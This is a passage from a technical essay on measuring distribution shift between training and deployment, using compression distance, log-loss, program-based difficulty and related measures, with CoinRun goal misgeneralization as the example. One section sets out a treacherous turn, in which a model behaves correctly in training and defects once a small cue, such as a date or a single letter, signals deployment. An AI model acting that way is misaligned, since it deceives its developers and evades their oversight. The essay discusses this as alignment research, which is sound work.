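This ratio runs from 0 for identical objects to 1 for objects with nothing in common. *Information Distance: New Developments* (Vitányi, 2012) states that it is even less tractable than $K$, because no procedure can reliably approximate it, even from only above or only below.

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, turn the ratio into something a laptop can calculate. Describing $x$ and $y$ together costs about as much as describing $x$ and then describing $y$ with the help of $x$. So $K(y\mid x)$ is roughly $K(x,y)-K(x)$, and the numerator becomes

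$$\max\{K(x,y)-K(x),\;K(x,y)-K(y)\}=K(x,y)-\min\{K(x),K(y)\}.$$

They then replace $K$ with $C$, the size of a file after a real program such as gzip has compressed it, and replace the pair with the two files joined end to end, $xy$. The result is the *normalized compression distance*, or NCD:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-C_{\rm small}}{C_{\rm large}}.$$

Here $C_{\rm small}$ is the smaller of the two separate compressed sizes, $C(x)$ and $C(y)$, and $C_{\rm large}$ is the larger.

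If $y$ has the larger compressed size, the NCD is the number of extra bytes needed to store $y$ after $x$, divided by the compressed size of $y$ alone. Imperfections in real compressors can push the value slightly above 1.

### The two changes to CoinRun

Suppose that a training frame compresses to 1,000 bytes. (All the sizes in this example are invented.) The frame with the moved coin also compresses to 1,000 bytes alone, and to 1,040 when joined to the training frame. The frame with the desert compresses to 1,200 bytes alone and 1,900 joined. Then

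$$\mathrm{NCD}_{\rm coin}=\frac{1040-1000}{1000}=0.04,\qquad \mathrm{NCD}_{\rm background}=\frac{1900-1000}{1200}=0.75.$$

The background change comes out almost nineteen times as large as the coin change, but for a claim about goals, the coin change should be the larger one. The calculation doesn't involve rewards or behaviour. The 40 extra bytes record where a small object went, and the number of bytes would be the same if the object were a cloud.

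An analyst can reverse the order by compressing a different file. If a short text lists the positions of the coin, the wall and the enemies in each level, the background change has a distance of about zero and the coin change has a small positive distance. This works only because the analyst left out the scenery. If both files included the game's source code and artwork, a perfect compressor could describe either change as one altered setting, and the two distances would be nearly equal.

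Cilibrasi and Vitanyi acknowledge that the NCD reflects whichever similarity is strongest, which may not be the one the analyst intends. When they grouped works by Russian authors, first in the original language and then in English translation, the translations were grouped partly by translator. *Context Steering* (2025) describes the same problem more generally and proposes a way to amplify the features that separate known classes. To test a claim about goals, those classes would have to be situations where the goals agree and situations where they conflict, so the analyst would again need to know the goals first.

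A raw NCD also needs a baseline. In Cilibrasi and Vitanyi's experiments, distances often lay between 0.85 and 1.2, so most pairs of files appeared to have little in common, and the useful information was in small differences near the top of the scale. Compared with those distances, an NCD of 0.75 would suggest a close relationship. An evaluator should therefore also report the NCDs between ordinary pairs of training situations, computed with the same compressor.

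### How many extra bits deployment needs

The NCD is symmetric in its two files, but a generalization claim goes only from training to deployment, so material that occurs only in training does not weaken the claim. Suppose that a whole training set compresses to 10,000 bytes and a deployment frame is an exact copy of one of its frames. The frame compresses to 1,000 bytes alone but adds only 10 bytes when compressed together with the training set. The frame contains nothing new, yet the NCD is $(10{,}010-1{,}000)/10{,}000$, or about 0.90, because the training set contains so much that the frame lacks.

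The one-directional measure avoids this. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi define the *conditional compressed information* in $y$ given $x$ as

$$C(y\mid x)=C(xy)-C(x).$$

With the whole training set $B$ in place of $x$, this estimates $K(y\mid B)$, the information needed to describe the new situation beyond what training supplied. The copied frame scores 10 bytes. The survey *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) describes a classifier that uses the same quantity. It joins all the training examples of each class and assigns a new item to the class whose examples let it be stored in the fewest extra bytes. An evaluator could use the same procedure to find which stage of a model's training a deployment situation most resembles.

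The one-directional scores are 40 bytes for the CoinRun frame with the moved coin and 900 bytes for the desert frame, so the order is still wrong. A larger reference set could narrow the gap. If other training levels had deserts, for instance, the compressor could copy the sand from them. But the moved coin would still take few bytes to encode.

### Log-loss as a novelty score

Compressors like gzip save space by finding repeated strings. Others predict each symbol from the ones before it and give likely symbols shorter codes, so any model that outputs probabilities for the next symbol can serve as a compressor. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, do this with language models and arithmetic coding. Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the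 part that belongs to the actual first symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and continues to the end of the text. In their example, "AIXI", the A narrows the interval to 0–0.45 and the first I narrows it to 0.09–0.36. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text. A likely text leaves a wide interval, so a few binary digits are enough to specify a number in it.

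For a model that gives symbol $x_i$ the probability $\rho(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ after the earlier symbols, the code length is, to within a couple of bits,

$$L(x_{1:n})=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\rho(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

The number of bits needed to encode a text using a language model's predictions is the model's *log-loss*, the same quantity that developers minimize in training. A word with probability one half takes one bit to encode, and a word with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. Log-loss per word can therefore serve as a novelty score. It measures novelty relative to what the model learned from its training set, so the evaluator doesn't need to store or search that set.

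An idealized predictor of CoinRun levels shows how much this helps. After $N$ levels with the coin at the wall, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for events that have never occurred, gives a probability of $1/(N+2)$ that the next coin lies elsewhere. After a hundred million levels, encoding a moved coin takes about 27 bits, plus a few more to specify its position. Encoding a new desert would probably take thousands. The number of bits for the moved coin depends on how rare the move is, not on how it affects the agent's goal. An evaluator could map where in the frame the surprise falls, and a coin-sized spot of 27 bits might well stand out in an otherwise predictable level, but so would any other small novelty, and most of these are harmless.

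An unusual input can still have a low log-loss. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà et al., 2019) examines image models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, largely because smooth, plain images are easy for almost any model to predict. If a plain blue sky replaced the forest in CoinRun, log-loss might likewise fall below its level in training.

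Serrà and colleagues correct for this by comparing the model's code length with the image's size under a general-purpose compressor. Both encode a simple foreign image in few bits, so the comparison removes the advantage the image gets from being simple. Across 12 datasets and two kinds of image model, the corrected score performed about as well as or better than the best detectors of the time. The correction is still necessary with newer systems, since *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias toward simple images in rectified flows, a more recent kind of image generator.

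### Matching training data to a target task

Compression distance can predict some things about learning. *ZIP-FIT* (Obbad, Mlauzi et al., 2024) used it to choose fine-tuning data for language models. Given examples of the target task and a large pool of candidate texts, the method calculates each candidate's average NCD to the examples, subtracts it from 1 to get an alignment score, and keeps the highest-scoring candidates.

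They first checked whether alignment predicts results. They fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, on datasets of varying alignment with ProofNet, a benchmark that includes translating mathematical statements into a language a computer can check. Higher alignment led to lower log-loss on ProofNet's test questions, accounting for 90% of the variance in GPT-2's results and 75% in Mistral 7B's. However, one of the datasets was ProofNet's own validation set, so part of the correlation comes from a match that was obvious without compression.

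Obbad and colleagues then compared ZIP-FIT with DSIR, which matches the frequencies of words and word pairs, and D4, which filters data using a neural network's representations. The pool for the mathematical task held about 185,000 sequences, including some ordinary web text. Models reached their lowest loss up to 62.8% faster when trained on ZIP-FIT's selection than on DSIR's. On a second task, writing Python code, the speed-up was as high as 85.1%.

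They also report that lighter compression works better. A model trained on data chosen with LZ4, a fast and crude compressor, solved 12.19% of the problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 11.58% for gzip. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference is one problem.

These results support using compression distance for claims about competence in tasks with rigid syntax. Obbad and colleagues acknowledge that gzip may miss paraphrases. They mainly measured log-loss and did not test whether the selected data changed a model's goals.

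Hurwitz and colleagues compared compression with simple conventional classifiers more broadly, and the results varied greatly with the type of data. With full training sets, the best compression method correctly identified 93.6% of Android malware samples, against 85.2% for the best conventional classifier. Compression was slightly behind on news topics, at 90.6% against 92.7%, and far behind on handwritten digits, at 38.5% against 96.9%. With 1,000 training images of digits, few enough to calculate every NCD, compression was almost level.

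### Where real compressors fail

A file's distance from itself should be close to zero, but in *Clustering with Compression for the Historian*, gzip gave a text of about 39,000 words an NCD of 0.97 from itself. Hurwitz and colleagues note that gzip usually searches for repetitions only within a window of the last 32 kilobytes. When it reaches the second copy of a long text, the matching passage in the first copy is out of range, which inflates the distance. Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega (2005), in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance*, traced such distortions in several compressors to the size of the objects and of the window.

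If a new situation is joined to the end of a whole training set, gzip compares it with only the last 32 kilobytes of the set, so reordering the files could change the score. A workable alternative is to compare the situation with one small piece of training data at a time and keep the lowest score, though large text corpora require faster ways of finding overlap.

*On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (Borbely, 2015) tests how file size affects the accuracy of NCD. Borbely sorted 500 malicious Android programs into four families by their NCD to one randomly chosen example of each family. The compressor lzma got 59.7% right, and bz2 got 29.8%, little better than guessing. When she used only reference examples smaller than 200 kilobytes, lzma rose to 82.5% and bz2 to 75.4%. Rearranging large files so that similar parts lay close together raised bz2 from 29.8% to 52.2%.

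Images need to be combined in their own way. When Hurwitz and colleagues added images of digits pixel by pixel instead of joining them end to end, accuracy rose from 27% to 85%. A game frame is also an image, so the same choice could strongly affect the distance between two CoinRun levels.

A better compressor doesn't always give a better distance. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi point out that the NCD subtracts and divides compressed sizes, so it can move away from the ideal value even when every size in the formula improves. Nobody can calculate how far off the NCD is, because the ideal value is uncomputable. Language models compress text far better than gzip, yet Hurwitz and colleagues describe the results of using them for NCD as unpredictable. They suspect that joining two unrelated texts produces an input that is out-of-distribution for the language model.

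A reported compression distance is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the compressor, its settings, the file sizes and how the files were joined. Evaluators can quickly check that the compressor is working as intended by measuring the distance between a file and itself for a few files.

### New situations that compress well

An autoencoder that generalizes well can miss novelty. Suppose a factory robot carries an autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. A controller stops the robot whenever the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. If the robot chases a dropped part and opens an emergency exit, the autoencoder rebuilds the daylight and open sky badly, and the robot stops. Now suppose the factory installs a machine with its own AI system. The robot has never worked alongside another AI, so a goal that worked well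 in training could make it behave badly. But the machine's panels and movements are familiar, so the autoencoder rebuilds the images well and the controller lets the robot continue.

A model that has learned general patterns will compress many situations that it never encountered. Delétang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, though they were not testing novelty detection. They trained small language models only on Wikipedia text. When used to compress image data, these models expanded it to between 185% and 216% of its original size, so their code length clearly marked the images as unfamiliar. Chinchilla 70B, a much larger model trained mainly on text, compressed the same images to 43.4%, compared with 58.5% for the PNG image format. These figures exclude the size of the models. An evaluator who relied on Chinchilla's code length alone could mistake images for familiar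 material.

Comparing a model with a general-purpose compressor gives some indication of how close data is to the model's training. The language model Llama 2 7B compressed Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, while gzip compressed pieces of the same length to 48.1%, a difference of 39 percentage points. On images the figures were 53.4% and 68.6%, a difference of 15 points. By this measure, text is much closer to the model's training than images are. But the gap between text and images would shrink as the model got better at compressing images, whether or not anyone had trained it to act on them.

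Another remedy is to have the robot's controller predict the next few camera images, add up the errors over time, and stop the robot if the total rises far above its usual level in training. A machine that looks ordinary but behaves strangely would eventually trigger a stop, and developers could add the episode to the training data. This wouldn't catch a model that predicts well but acts badly, such as a CoinRun agent that correctly predicts the coin will stay on its ledge and still runs past it.

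A situation can also compress well because the model has mistaken it for a familiar one. The code length is then low even though the model is responding to the wrong situation. Even if training covered every situation the model can represent compactly, the model might still sort new situations among them differently than its developers would.

### Prediction without a fixed distribution

A more basic objection concerns the idea of a shift itself. *Solomonoff induction* is an ideal method of prediction that combines every predictor a computer could run. As Delétang and colleagues set it out, a predictor $q$ whose program is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so shorter programs count for more:

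$$S(x_{1:n})=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,q(x_{1:n}).$$

Since the sum includes every $q$, the log-loss of the whole mixture can exceed that of any single predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program:

$$-\log_2 S(x_{1:n})\;\le\;-\log_2 q(x_{1:n})+\ell(q).$$

The bound holds for any sequence of data, even if early and late observations come from different distributions. If the world changes halfway through, the mixture already includes a program that describes a world with that change. "Distribution shift" then has no strict meaning, because there is no fixed distribution to shift from.

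Such a predictor is still subject to the dangers that people attribute to distribution shift. The mixture can include a program that matches the correct one throughout training and departs from it only when a wrong answer would do great harm. Safety researchers call this a *treacherous turn*. It is part of the wider problem of *inner alignment*, which is how to ensure that a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for. Suppose that at the critical moment the harmful program holds three quarters of the total weight and the correct one holds the rest. The mixture then gives the correct answer a probability of about one quarter, for a log-loss of about two bits. The bound easily allows a loss of this size, and it doesn't depend on how much damage the error does.

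To make such a turn, a program needs some sign that training is over. Any detail will do if it distinguishes training, where mistakes have few consequences, from deployment, where they can have large ones. The detail can be as short as a date. The language model that played "Alice" and "Bob" changed its behaviour in response to a single letter, which adds almost nothing to a code length.

Real models, however, are not Solomonoff predictors. Developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before they deploy it, so its training data form a definite reference set, and we can meaningfully measure how many extra bits it takes to describe a new situation given that set. But a low score still isn't evidence of safety, since those few extra bits might encode the sign that training has ended.

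## Compare the programs that solve the two tasks

Program-based measures compare what an agent has to do in two situations and disregard how the situations look. The analyst takes a program that succeeds in training and one that succeeds in deployment, and works out how much of the deployment program is missing from the training program. If the training program also works in deployment, the distance is zero, as when a game moves from a forest to a desert but the same way of playing still wins.

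### Generalization difficulty

Chollet calls his version of this measure *generalization difficulty*. He needed it for a formula that rates intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, because a system deserves more credit for a skill its training did little to prepare it for.

In his set-up, a task consists of a procedure that generates situations and a rule that scores responses. A learning system goes through a *curriculum*, the series of situations and feedback that makes up its training. It then produces a program that has to handle new situations without any further learning. The analyst chooses a threshold $\theta$, the score at which the task counts as solved. For a task $T$ and a curriculum $C$, the generalization difficulty is

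$$GD^{\theta}_{T,C}=\frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T}\mid TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})}.$$

- $H$ is Chollet's symbol for Kolmogorov complexity. A program is itself a string, so it has a complexity like any other string.
- $Sol^{\theta}_{T}$ is the shortest program that scores at least $\theta$ in the new situations.
- $TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C}$ is the shortest program that gets the best possible score on the curriculum.
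- The numerator is the number of bits it takes to produce $Sol$ for someone who already has $TrainSol$.
- The denominator is the number of bits it takes to produce $Sol$ from nothing.

The ratio is 0 if the training solution already solves the deployment task and 1 if it doesn't help at all. Chollet describes the ratio as the fraction of the solution "explained by" the training solution, but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained.

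Chollet argues that the shortest training program contains only what training required, so it may lack something that deployment requires. This is his answer to the objection that the definition might seem to go against Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest rule that fits. He gives an example with three points on a line: −0.75 has the label "false", while 0.15 and −0.1 have the label "true". If a learner has seen only −0.75 and 0.15, one of the shortest programs is "true if $x$ is greater than 0", which gets −0.1 wrong. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one is longer but gets −0.1 right. The CoinRun agent that runs to the right is like the rule "greater than 0", because its training didn't require the extra code that would find a coin.

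Chollet's verbal definition also differs slightly from his formula. The verbal definition counts the bits needed to turn the training solution into *a* program that scores at least $\theta$, while the formula uses the shortest such program. Suppose the deployment levels have no enemies. The training program still works, so the verbal definition gives zero. The shortest solution has no dodging code, so the formula adds a few bits for the instruction to delete that code. The verbal definition is better for a generalization claim, because it doesn't matter whether the deployed program contains code it no longer needs.

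### The calculation for CoinRun

Suppose programs receive a list of the objects in a level and their positions. The shortest program that wins every training level runs right and dodges hazards. It is 150 bits long (the lengths in this example are invented), of which 140 bits handle moving and dodging and 10 keep it heading right.

After the background change, this program still collects the coin and is still the shortest one that does. It needs no new bits apart from a trivial instruction to copy the program, so the generalization difficulty is 0.

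After the coin change, a program has to find the coin and plan a route to it. The shortest one takes 200 bits. It can reuse the 140 bits for moving and dodging, but the other 60 are new:

$$GD_{\rm coin}=\frac{60}{200}=0.30.$$

The coin change now ranks above the background change, as a claim about goals requires. This is partly because we assumed that programs read positions and not pixels, which removes the scenery. Compressing a text file of positions gave the right order for the same reason. But if the file also listed the clouds, compression would give a moved cloud about the same distance as a moved coin. The program comparison would give the moved cloud a distance of 0, because running right still wins. The scoring rule determines which objects matter, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them.

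Comparing the programs also separates two cases that every taxonomy puts in the same category. The difficulty is 0 when the coin lies one step from the wall, where running right still collects it, and 0.30 when it lies on a high ledge near the start.

The result could be quite different if the programs read raw pixels. The shortest training program might recognize ledges by their contrast with dark trees, and it would then need thousands of bits of new code to handle a desert. The background change could easily come out larger than the coin change, which would be appropriate for a claim about competence. An analyst can isolate the choice of goal by giving the programs positions, or include perception as well by giving them pixels.

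The difficulty depends on the threshold $\theta$ as well as the input. If one deployment level in a hundred has a moved coin, the old program, which runs right, still collects 99% of the coins. It passes if $\theta$ is 95%, so the difficulty is 0, but it fails if $\theta$ is 99.5%, and the difficulty rises to 0.30. Someone worried about a single irreversible action would have to set $\theta$ to 100% or apply the measure to the one level in question.

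Chollet also offers a developer-aware version, which adds the system's initial state to what the analyst may use for free:

$$GD^{\theta}_{IS,T,C}=\frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T}\mid TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C},\,IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})}.$$

If a developer has built in a coin detector that supplies 50 of the 60 missing bits, the difficulty falls to 10/200, or 0.05, even though the levels are the same. Another variant replaces $TrainSol$ with the solution of one task and $Sol$ with the solution of a second task. An evaluator who knows what the training task was, but not which levels the agent played, can use that version.

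### The choice of programming language

Changing the programming language changes a Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, so Chollet treats $H$ as independent of the language "to a constant". Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that the constant can be arbitrarily large and that it distorts a ratio far more than a length.

His argument for the size of the constant uses a string that records $N$ tosses of a fair coin. In a given language, the shortest program that prints the string almost certainly takes about $N$ bits. If we extend the language with one short command that prints exactly this string, the string's complexity falls to only a few bits. Its complexity in the two languages therefore differs by about $N$ bits.

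Next, suppose that in one language the numerator of the generalization difficulty is 1 and the denominator is 100. The difficulty is 1/100, so training has supplied almost the whole solution. In a second language, every complexity is greater by 1,000,000. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}001}{1{,}000{,}100}\approx 0.9999.$$

The same task has gone from one end of the scale to the other. In that second language, the coin change would have a difficulty of 1,000,060/1,000,200 (0.99986) and the background change one of 1,000,000/1,000,150 (0.99985), so their difficulties are almost equal.

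One can reply that no reasonable person would use such a language, since each of its programs would be more than a million bits long. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a machine with no short programs in order to prove a result about an idealized agent, and Leike and Hutter call their choice of machine "unnatural" because it has no short programs. In Gurevich's column, written as a dialogue, a former student suggests using a language with as little built-in information as possible, fixed in advance. Gurevich grants that this is "true, at least in principle".

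The student's reply has some support. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Kolmogorov held that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is almost the same in any "reasonable" language. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines another measure based on shortest programs. It averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The paper reports that the ranking of a few simple agents depended little on which natural machine was chosen.

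Leike and Hutter are much less optimistic about that measure. They prove that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen suitably, and they conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also see no answer in sight to which machine is the natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that requiring the chosen language to have a short translator into some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of the reference.

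Fixing a language makes two evaluators' numbers comparable, but it doesn't make them right. A constant that hardly matters for *War and Peace* can still be much larger than the 60 bits that the coin-seeking program adds. Reporting those 60 bits as well as the ratio can partly answer Gurevich's objection, because changing the language shifts a length by a constant but can change a ratio by any amount.

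The language also causes a problem for claims about goals, whatever the ratio, because it can determine which goal the measure attributes to training. Suppose a language happens to have a one-word command for "head for the nearest coin" that takes 8 bits, while "keep heading right" takes 10. The shortest program that solves the training task is then the one that seeks the coin. That program still works after the coin moves, so the measure gives the change a difficulty of 0.

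Gurevich adds that nobody can compute $H$, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. Suppose some computable function $f$ always came within $N$ bits of $H$. Then $f(s)-N$ would be a computable lower bound on $H(s)$. By a known theorem, every computable lower bound on $H$ stays below some fixed number, so $f$ would too, and therefore so would $H$. But $H$ grows without limit, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of any given length.

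A search through all programs still approaches the true value from above. But Vitányi explains in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) that, however long the search runs, the estimate remains too high by more than any chosen amount for infinitely many strings. This is especially awkward for a ratio, because overestimating the numerator makes deployment look too far from training, while overestimating the denominator makes it look too near, and the analyst can't tell which error is larger.

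Vitányi considers it sounder to restrict the problem until the complexity becomes computable. For CoinRun, an analyst could design a small language without loops, so that every program stops, and search through all programs from the shortest up. This would find the true shortest solutions in that language, but the choice of language would matter even more.

Gurevich doesn't think Chollet's approach needs its mathematical foundation. He thinks Kolmogorov complexity usually serves as inspiration for such work, and that it can do so here.

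### Programs as graphs

*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the shortest program with one that somebody has written. Each program is a graph whose nodes are ready-made steps, such as running a web search or saving a file, and whose arrows show how data flow between steps. Loops and recursion are difficult to express in these graphs, which helps keep the programs simple enough to compare.

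The comparison begins with pairs of nodes. Two nodes of different types have a similarity $w$ of 0. For nodes of the same type, $w$ is the share of their settings that match. A search procedure then finds the largest arrangement of connected steps that the two graphs have in common, and pairs up its nodes. For graphs with $|V'|$ and $|V''|$ nodes, the *divergence* is

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{|V'|\,|V''|}.$$

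It is 0 for identical programs and 1 for programs that share nothing.

In CoinRun, the program that runs right might have four nodes: read the positions, head right, dodge hazards and press the buttons. The program that seeks the coin might have five: read the positions, find the coin, plot a course, dodge hazards and press the buttons. Three nodes are identical and connected in the same way, so

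$$\Delta=1-\frac{3^2}{4\times5}=0.55.$$

When the background changes, the same program solves both tasks, so the divergence is 0. The divergences are again in the order needed to support a claim about goals.

The divergence depends on how the library divides the work into nodes. If the library has a single "go to target" node, with separate settings for target and speed, each program has four nodes. Three match completely and the fourth matches only on speed, so the similarities add up to 3.5 and the divergence is $1-12.25/16$, or about 0.23. Changing the library has cut the divergence by more than half, although the game is the same.

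To measure how far a task lies from a whole curriculum, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues take the smallest divergence between its solution and any training solution:

$$\Omega(T',C)=\min_{T\in C}\Delta(G_{P'_{opt}},G_{P_T}).$$

Here $G_{P'_{opt}}$ is the graph of the best program for the new task $T'$, and $G_{P_T}$ is the graph of a program for the training task $T$. $\Omega$ is called the *domain distance*.

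They calculated average divergences for seven kinds of everyday computing task, such as scheduling a job or playing a video. Programs for the same kind of task had divergences between 0.031 and 0.15, while programs for different kinds had divergences between 0.297 and 0.99. The smallest divergence between different kinds was between searching Google and searching Google and saving the results to a file. The largest was between saving search results and replying to messages on Telegram. The measure groups programs much as a person would, which is a reasonable first check, although people also designed the nodes.

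Because its formula takes a minimum over training programs, the domain distance compares the new program with one training program at a time and doesn't account for parts that come from different ones. This matters for generalization because a system that has learned to search Google and, separately, to save a list to a file may have everything it needs to do both together. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues use this case as an example of a mid-range task, with a distance between 0.4 and 0.7. Their figure of 0.297 for the two kinds of search program falls below that range.

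They then fine-tuned four language models to write such programs and scored each program by how far it diverged from a reference program. The average domain distance between training and test tasks was only 0.09, about the same as the distance between two programs for the same kind of task. The experiments show how well the models learned when given more examples or computing power, but not whether the models fail more often as the distance grows.

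### Editing what the agent knows

*Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (Alspector, 2021) compares what an agent must know before and after it adapts to something new. The paper divides the agent's model of the world into a store of knowledge and a fixed program that uses this knowledge to make predictions. Because the program stays about the same size, the paper measures only how much of the store has to change.

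If the store is a knowledge graph, whose nodes are concepts and whose links are relations between them, the edits are new nodes and links. If it is a curve fitted to data, the edits are changes to the curve's formula. If it is a neural network, they are changes to a compressed copy of the network's connections. The same novelty can require a small edit for one task and a large one for another. Alspector's main example is the coronavirus pandemic. Knowing that the virus caused an infectious disease was enough to recommend quarantine and handwashing. Once people learned that it spread through the air, they added masks. Vaccine makers needed its molecular structure, which was a much larger addition.

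The *representation edit distance* is the size of the edit divided by the compressed size of the store after adaptation. Alspector suggests that the size of the edit may simply be the difference between the two compressed sizes:

$$RED\approx\frac{C_{\rm post}-C_{\rm pre}}{C_{\rm post}}.$$

Here $C_{\rm pre}$ is the size of an optimal learner's store after training, and $C_{\rm post}$ is its size after the learner has adapted.

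This shortcut would fail badly for a claim about goals. Suppose the CoinRun agent's knowledge graph contains the link "reward comes from the wall" and the correct version is "reward comes from the coin". "Wall" and "coin" have the same length, so the two graphs are the same size and the difference is 0, even though the goals differ. Counting the edits would give a small but nonzero difference, because one link is wrong among many correct ones.

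Alspector gives only hypothetical examples and measured nothing. He leaves to future work whether the distance predicts how hard it is for an agent to adapt. An evaluator would also need the adapted store of knowledge to compare with the original, and before deployment would have to get it by working out what the agent ought to learn.

### Counting the solutions that fit the training data

Many different programs usually solve the same training task, and generalization difficulty considers only the shortest. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, take account of all of them. They start from a *hypothesis space*, a very large set of functions that might solve the task, and ask what share of the functions that fit the training data also do well on the test. The information that a developer must add through the design of the model and its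 training, beyond what the data supply, is

$$\tilde I=-\log P\big(e(\theta,p)\le\varepsilon\;\big|\;e(\theta,q)\le\epsilon\big).$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is a function drawn at random from the space, $e$ is its error, $q$ and $p$ are the training and test distributions, and $\epsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ are the errors allowed on each. If one in eight of the policies that win every training level also wins when the coin moves, the coin change requires 3 bits. If policies read only positions and ignore scenery, every policy that wins in training also wins in the desert, and the background change requires 0 bits. The definition therefore correctly places the coin change farther from training than the background change, and it directly measures how much training leaves undetermined.

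Nobody can list all the functions in such a space, so Boopathy and colleagues derive an upper bound. The bound depends on the Wasserstein distance $W(p,q)$ between the training and test distributions, which is the smallest average distance the training examples would have to move to match the test distribution. When this distance is larger, a function must be closer to the correct one to guarantee a low test error, so a smaller share of functions qualifies.

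This term has the same problem as counting pixels. The Wasserstein distance compares inputs, so on CoinRun screens it would be small for the coin change and large for the background change. Although the definition depends on which policies succeed, the bound that makes it calculable depends largely on how the screens look.

The published estimates don't involve a distribution shift, because Boopathy and colleagues assume that the training examples are random draws from the test distribution. They estimate that ImageNet, a large set of photographs to classify, requires about $10^{41}$ bits. Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters that a model must learn to tell apart from one example each, requires about $10^{145}$ bits. The estimates grow exponentially with the number of ways in which inputs can vary, but much more slowly with the amount of detail in each input. They far exceed the size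 of any practical model, and Boopathy and colleagues warn that the measure is "not designed to be quantitatively precise".

A follow-up, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024), shows how much of this is due to the method. It draws sample functions that fit the training data, records their test errors, and fits a curve to those errors to estimate the probability of reaching the target error. It uses two hypothesis spaces, one of smooth functions built from a mathematical kernel and one of neural networks trained from different random starts.

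| Task | Upper bound (2023), bits | Kernel functions (2024), bits | Neural networks (2024), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | $1.48\times10^{16}$ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | $3.43\times10^{32}$ | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | $1.79\times10^{145}$ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The 2023 and 2024 methods put the tasks in the same order but agree on little else. (For Omniglot, the later experiment also used 5 classes at a time instead of 20.) Within the 2024 results, the choice between kernel functions and neural networks changes the requirement for MNIST by a factor of almost 70. The hypothesis space plays the same role here as the programming language does in Gurevich's objection. AlexNet, an image classifier, supplied $2.7\times10^{32}$ bits for CIFAR-10 by the 2023 method and none by the 2024 method, because random networks from the new hypothesis space already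 did better.

The new estimates also depend heavily on the fitted curve. A requirement of 2,670 bits means one success in $2^{2670}$ draws, which is too rare to observe, so the figure comes entirely from extrapolation.

Small requirements are easier to check. A developer could train a thousand CoinRun agents from different random starts and count how many collect a moved coin. If 125 of them do, the coin change requires 3 bits for this training procedure. If none do, it probably requires at least 8 bits or so. This method samples the agents that the procedure produces, so the developer doesn't have to find a shortest program or invent a language. But the developer does have to build the moved-coin levels and run the agents on them, which already reveals the failure.

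### What the network learned

The usefulness of a distance between programs depends on which programs are chosen to represent the tasks. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of models that write arithmetic programs, merges all programs that compute the same function, such as $x+x$ and $2x$, before it measures distances. This is possible for simple arithmetic, but in general two programs can behave identically and share no code. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs reduce this problem but don't remove it. Their remedy is to limit the available nodes so that there is one obvious way to do each task.

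Programs that agree in training but differ afterwards are a harder problem, because merging them would hide the difference that matters. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) found many such programs in an experiment with grid puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few demonstrations and apply it to a test grid. A model solved 28 of the puzzles by answering directly but not by writing a program. For 27 of these, the search for programs had found at least one that fitted every demonstration, but none that also got the test grid right.

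The measures also need a reference solution for deployment. In CoinRun, the designers can easily supply one because they know that the agent should get the coin. Chollet's formula has an advantage over a taxonomy here, because the analyst has to state only the intended goal and the search for the shortest training program would find the proxy, at least in principle. But for an assistant that should give honest advice, nobody can write the reference program, or even a scoring rule that would identify one.

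Even a perfect calculation would describe the tasks, not the model. Generalization difficulty is 0 for the background change because the shortest training program still works in a desert, but a network that had learned to run toward some feature of the forest would fail there. The measure can also err in the other direction, since a network that had learned to seek the coin would handle the coin change despite its difficulty of 0.30. To treat the shortest training solution as the one the network learned, an evaluator needs separate evidence that this kind of training favours programs that are short in something like the evaluator's chosen language.

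There may be no single program that describes an agent. In Langosco and colleagues' test with the permeable wall, "run right" described how the agent acted, and "reach the wall" described what it expected to be rewarded for. An analyst who compares programs has to pick one of them.

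## Measure distance in a model's internal representations

Comparing programs shows how two tasks differ, but a trained network may perform them in a way that no reference program describes. Representation-based measures examine the network itself. An evaluator runs it on training situations and new ones, records the intermediate numbers it computes, and calculates how far apart the two groups of numbers are.

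### Whose network, and which layer

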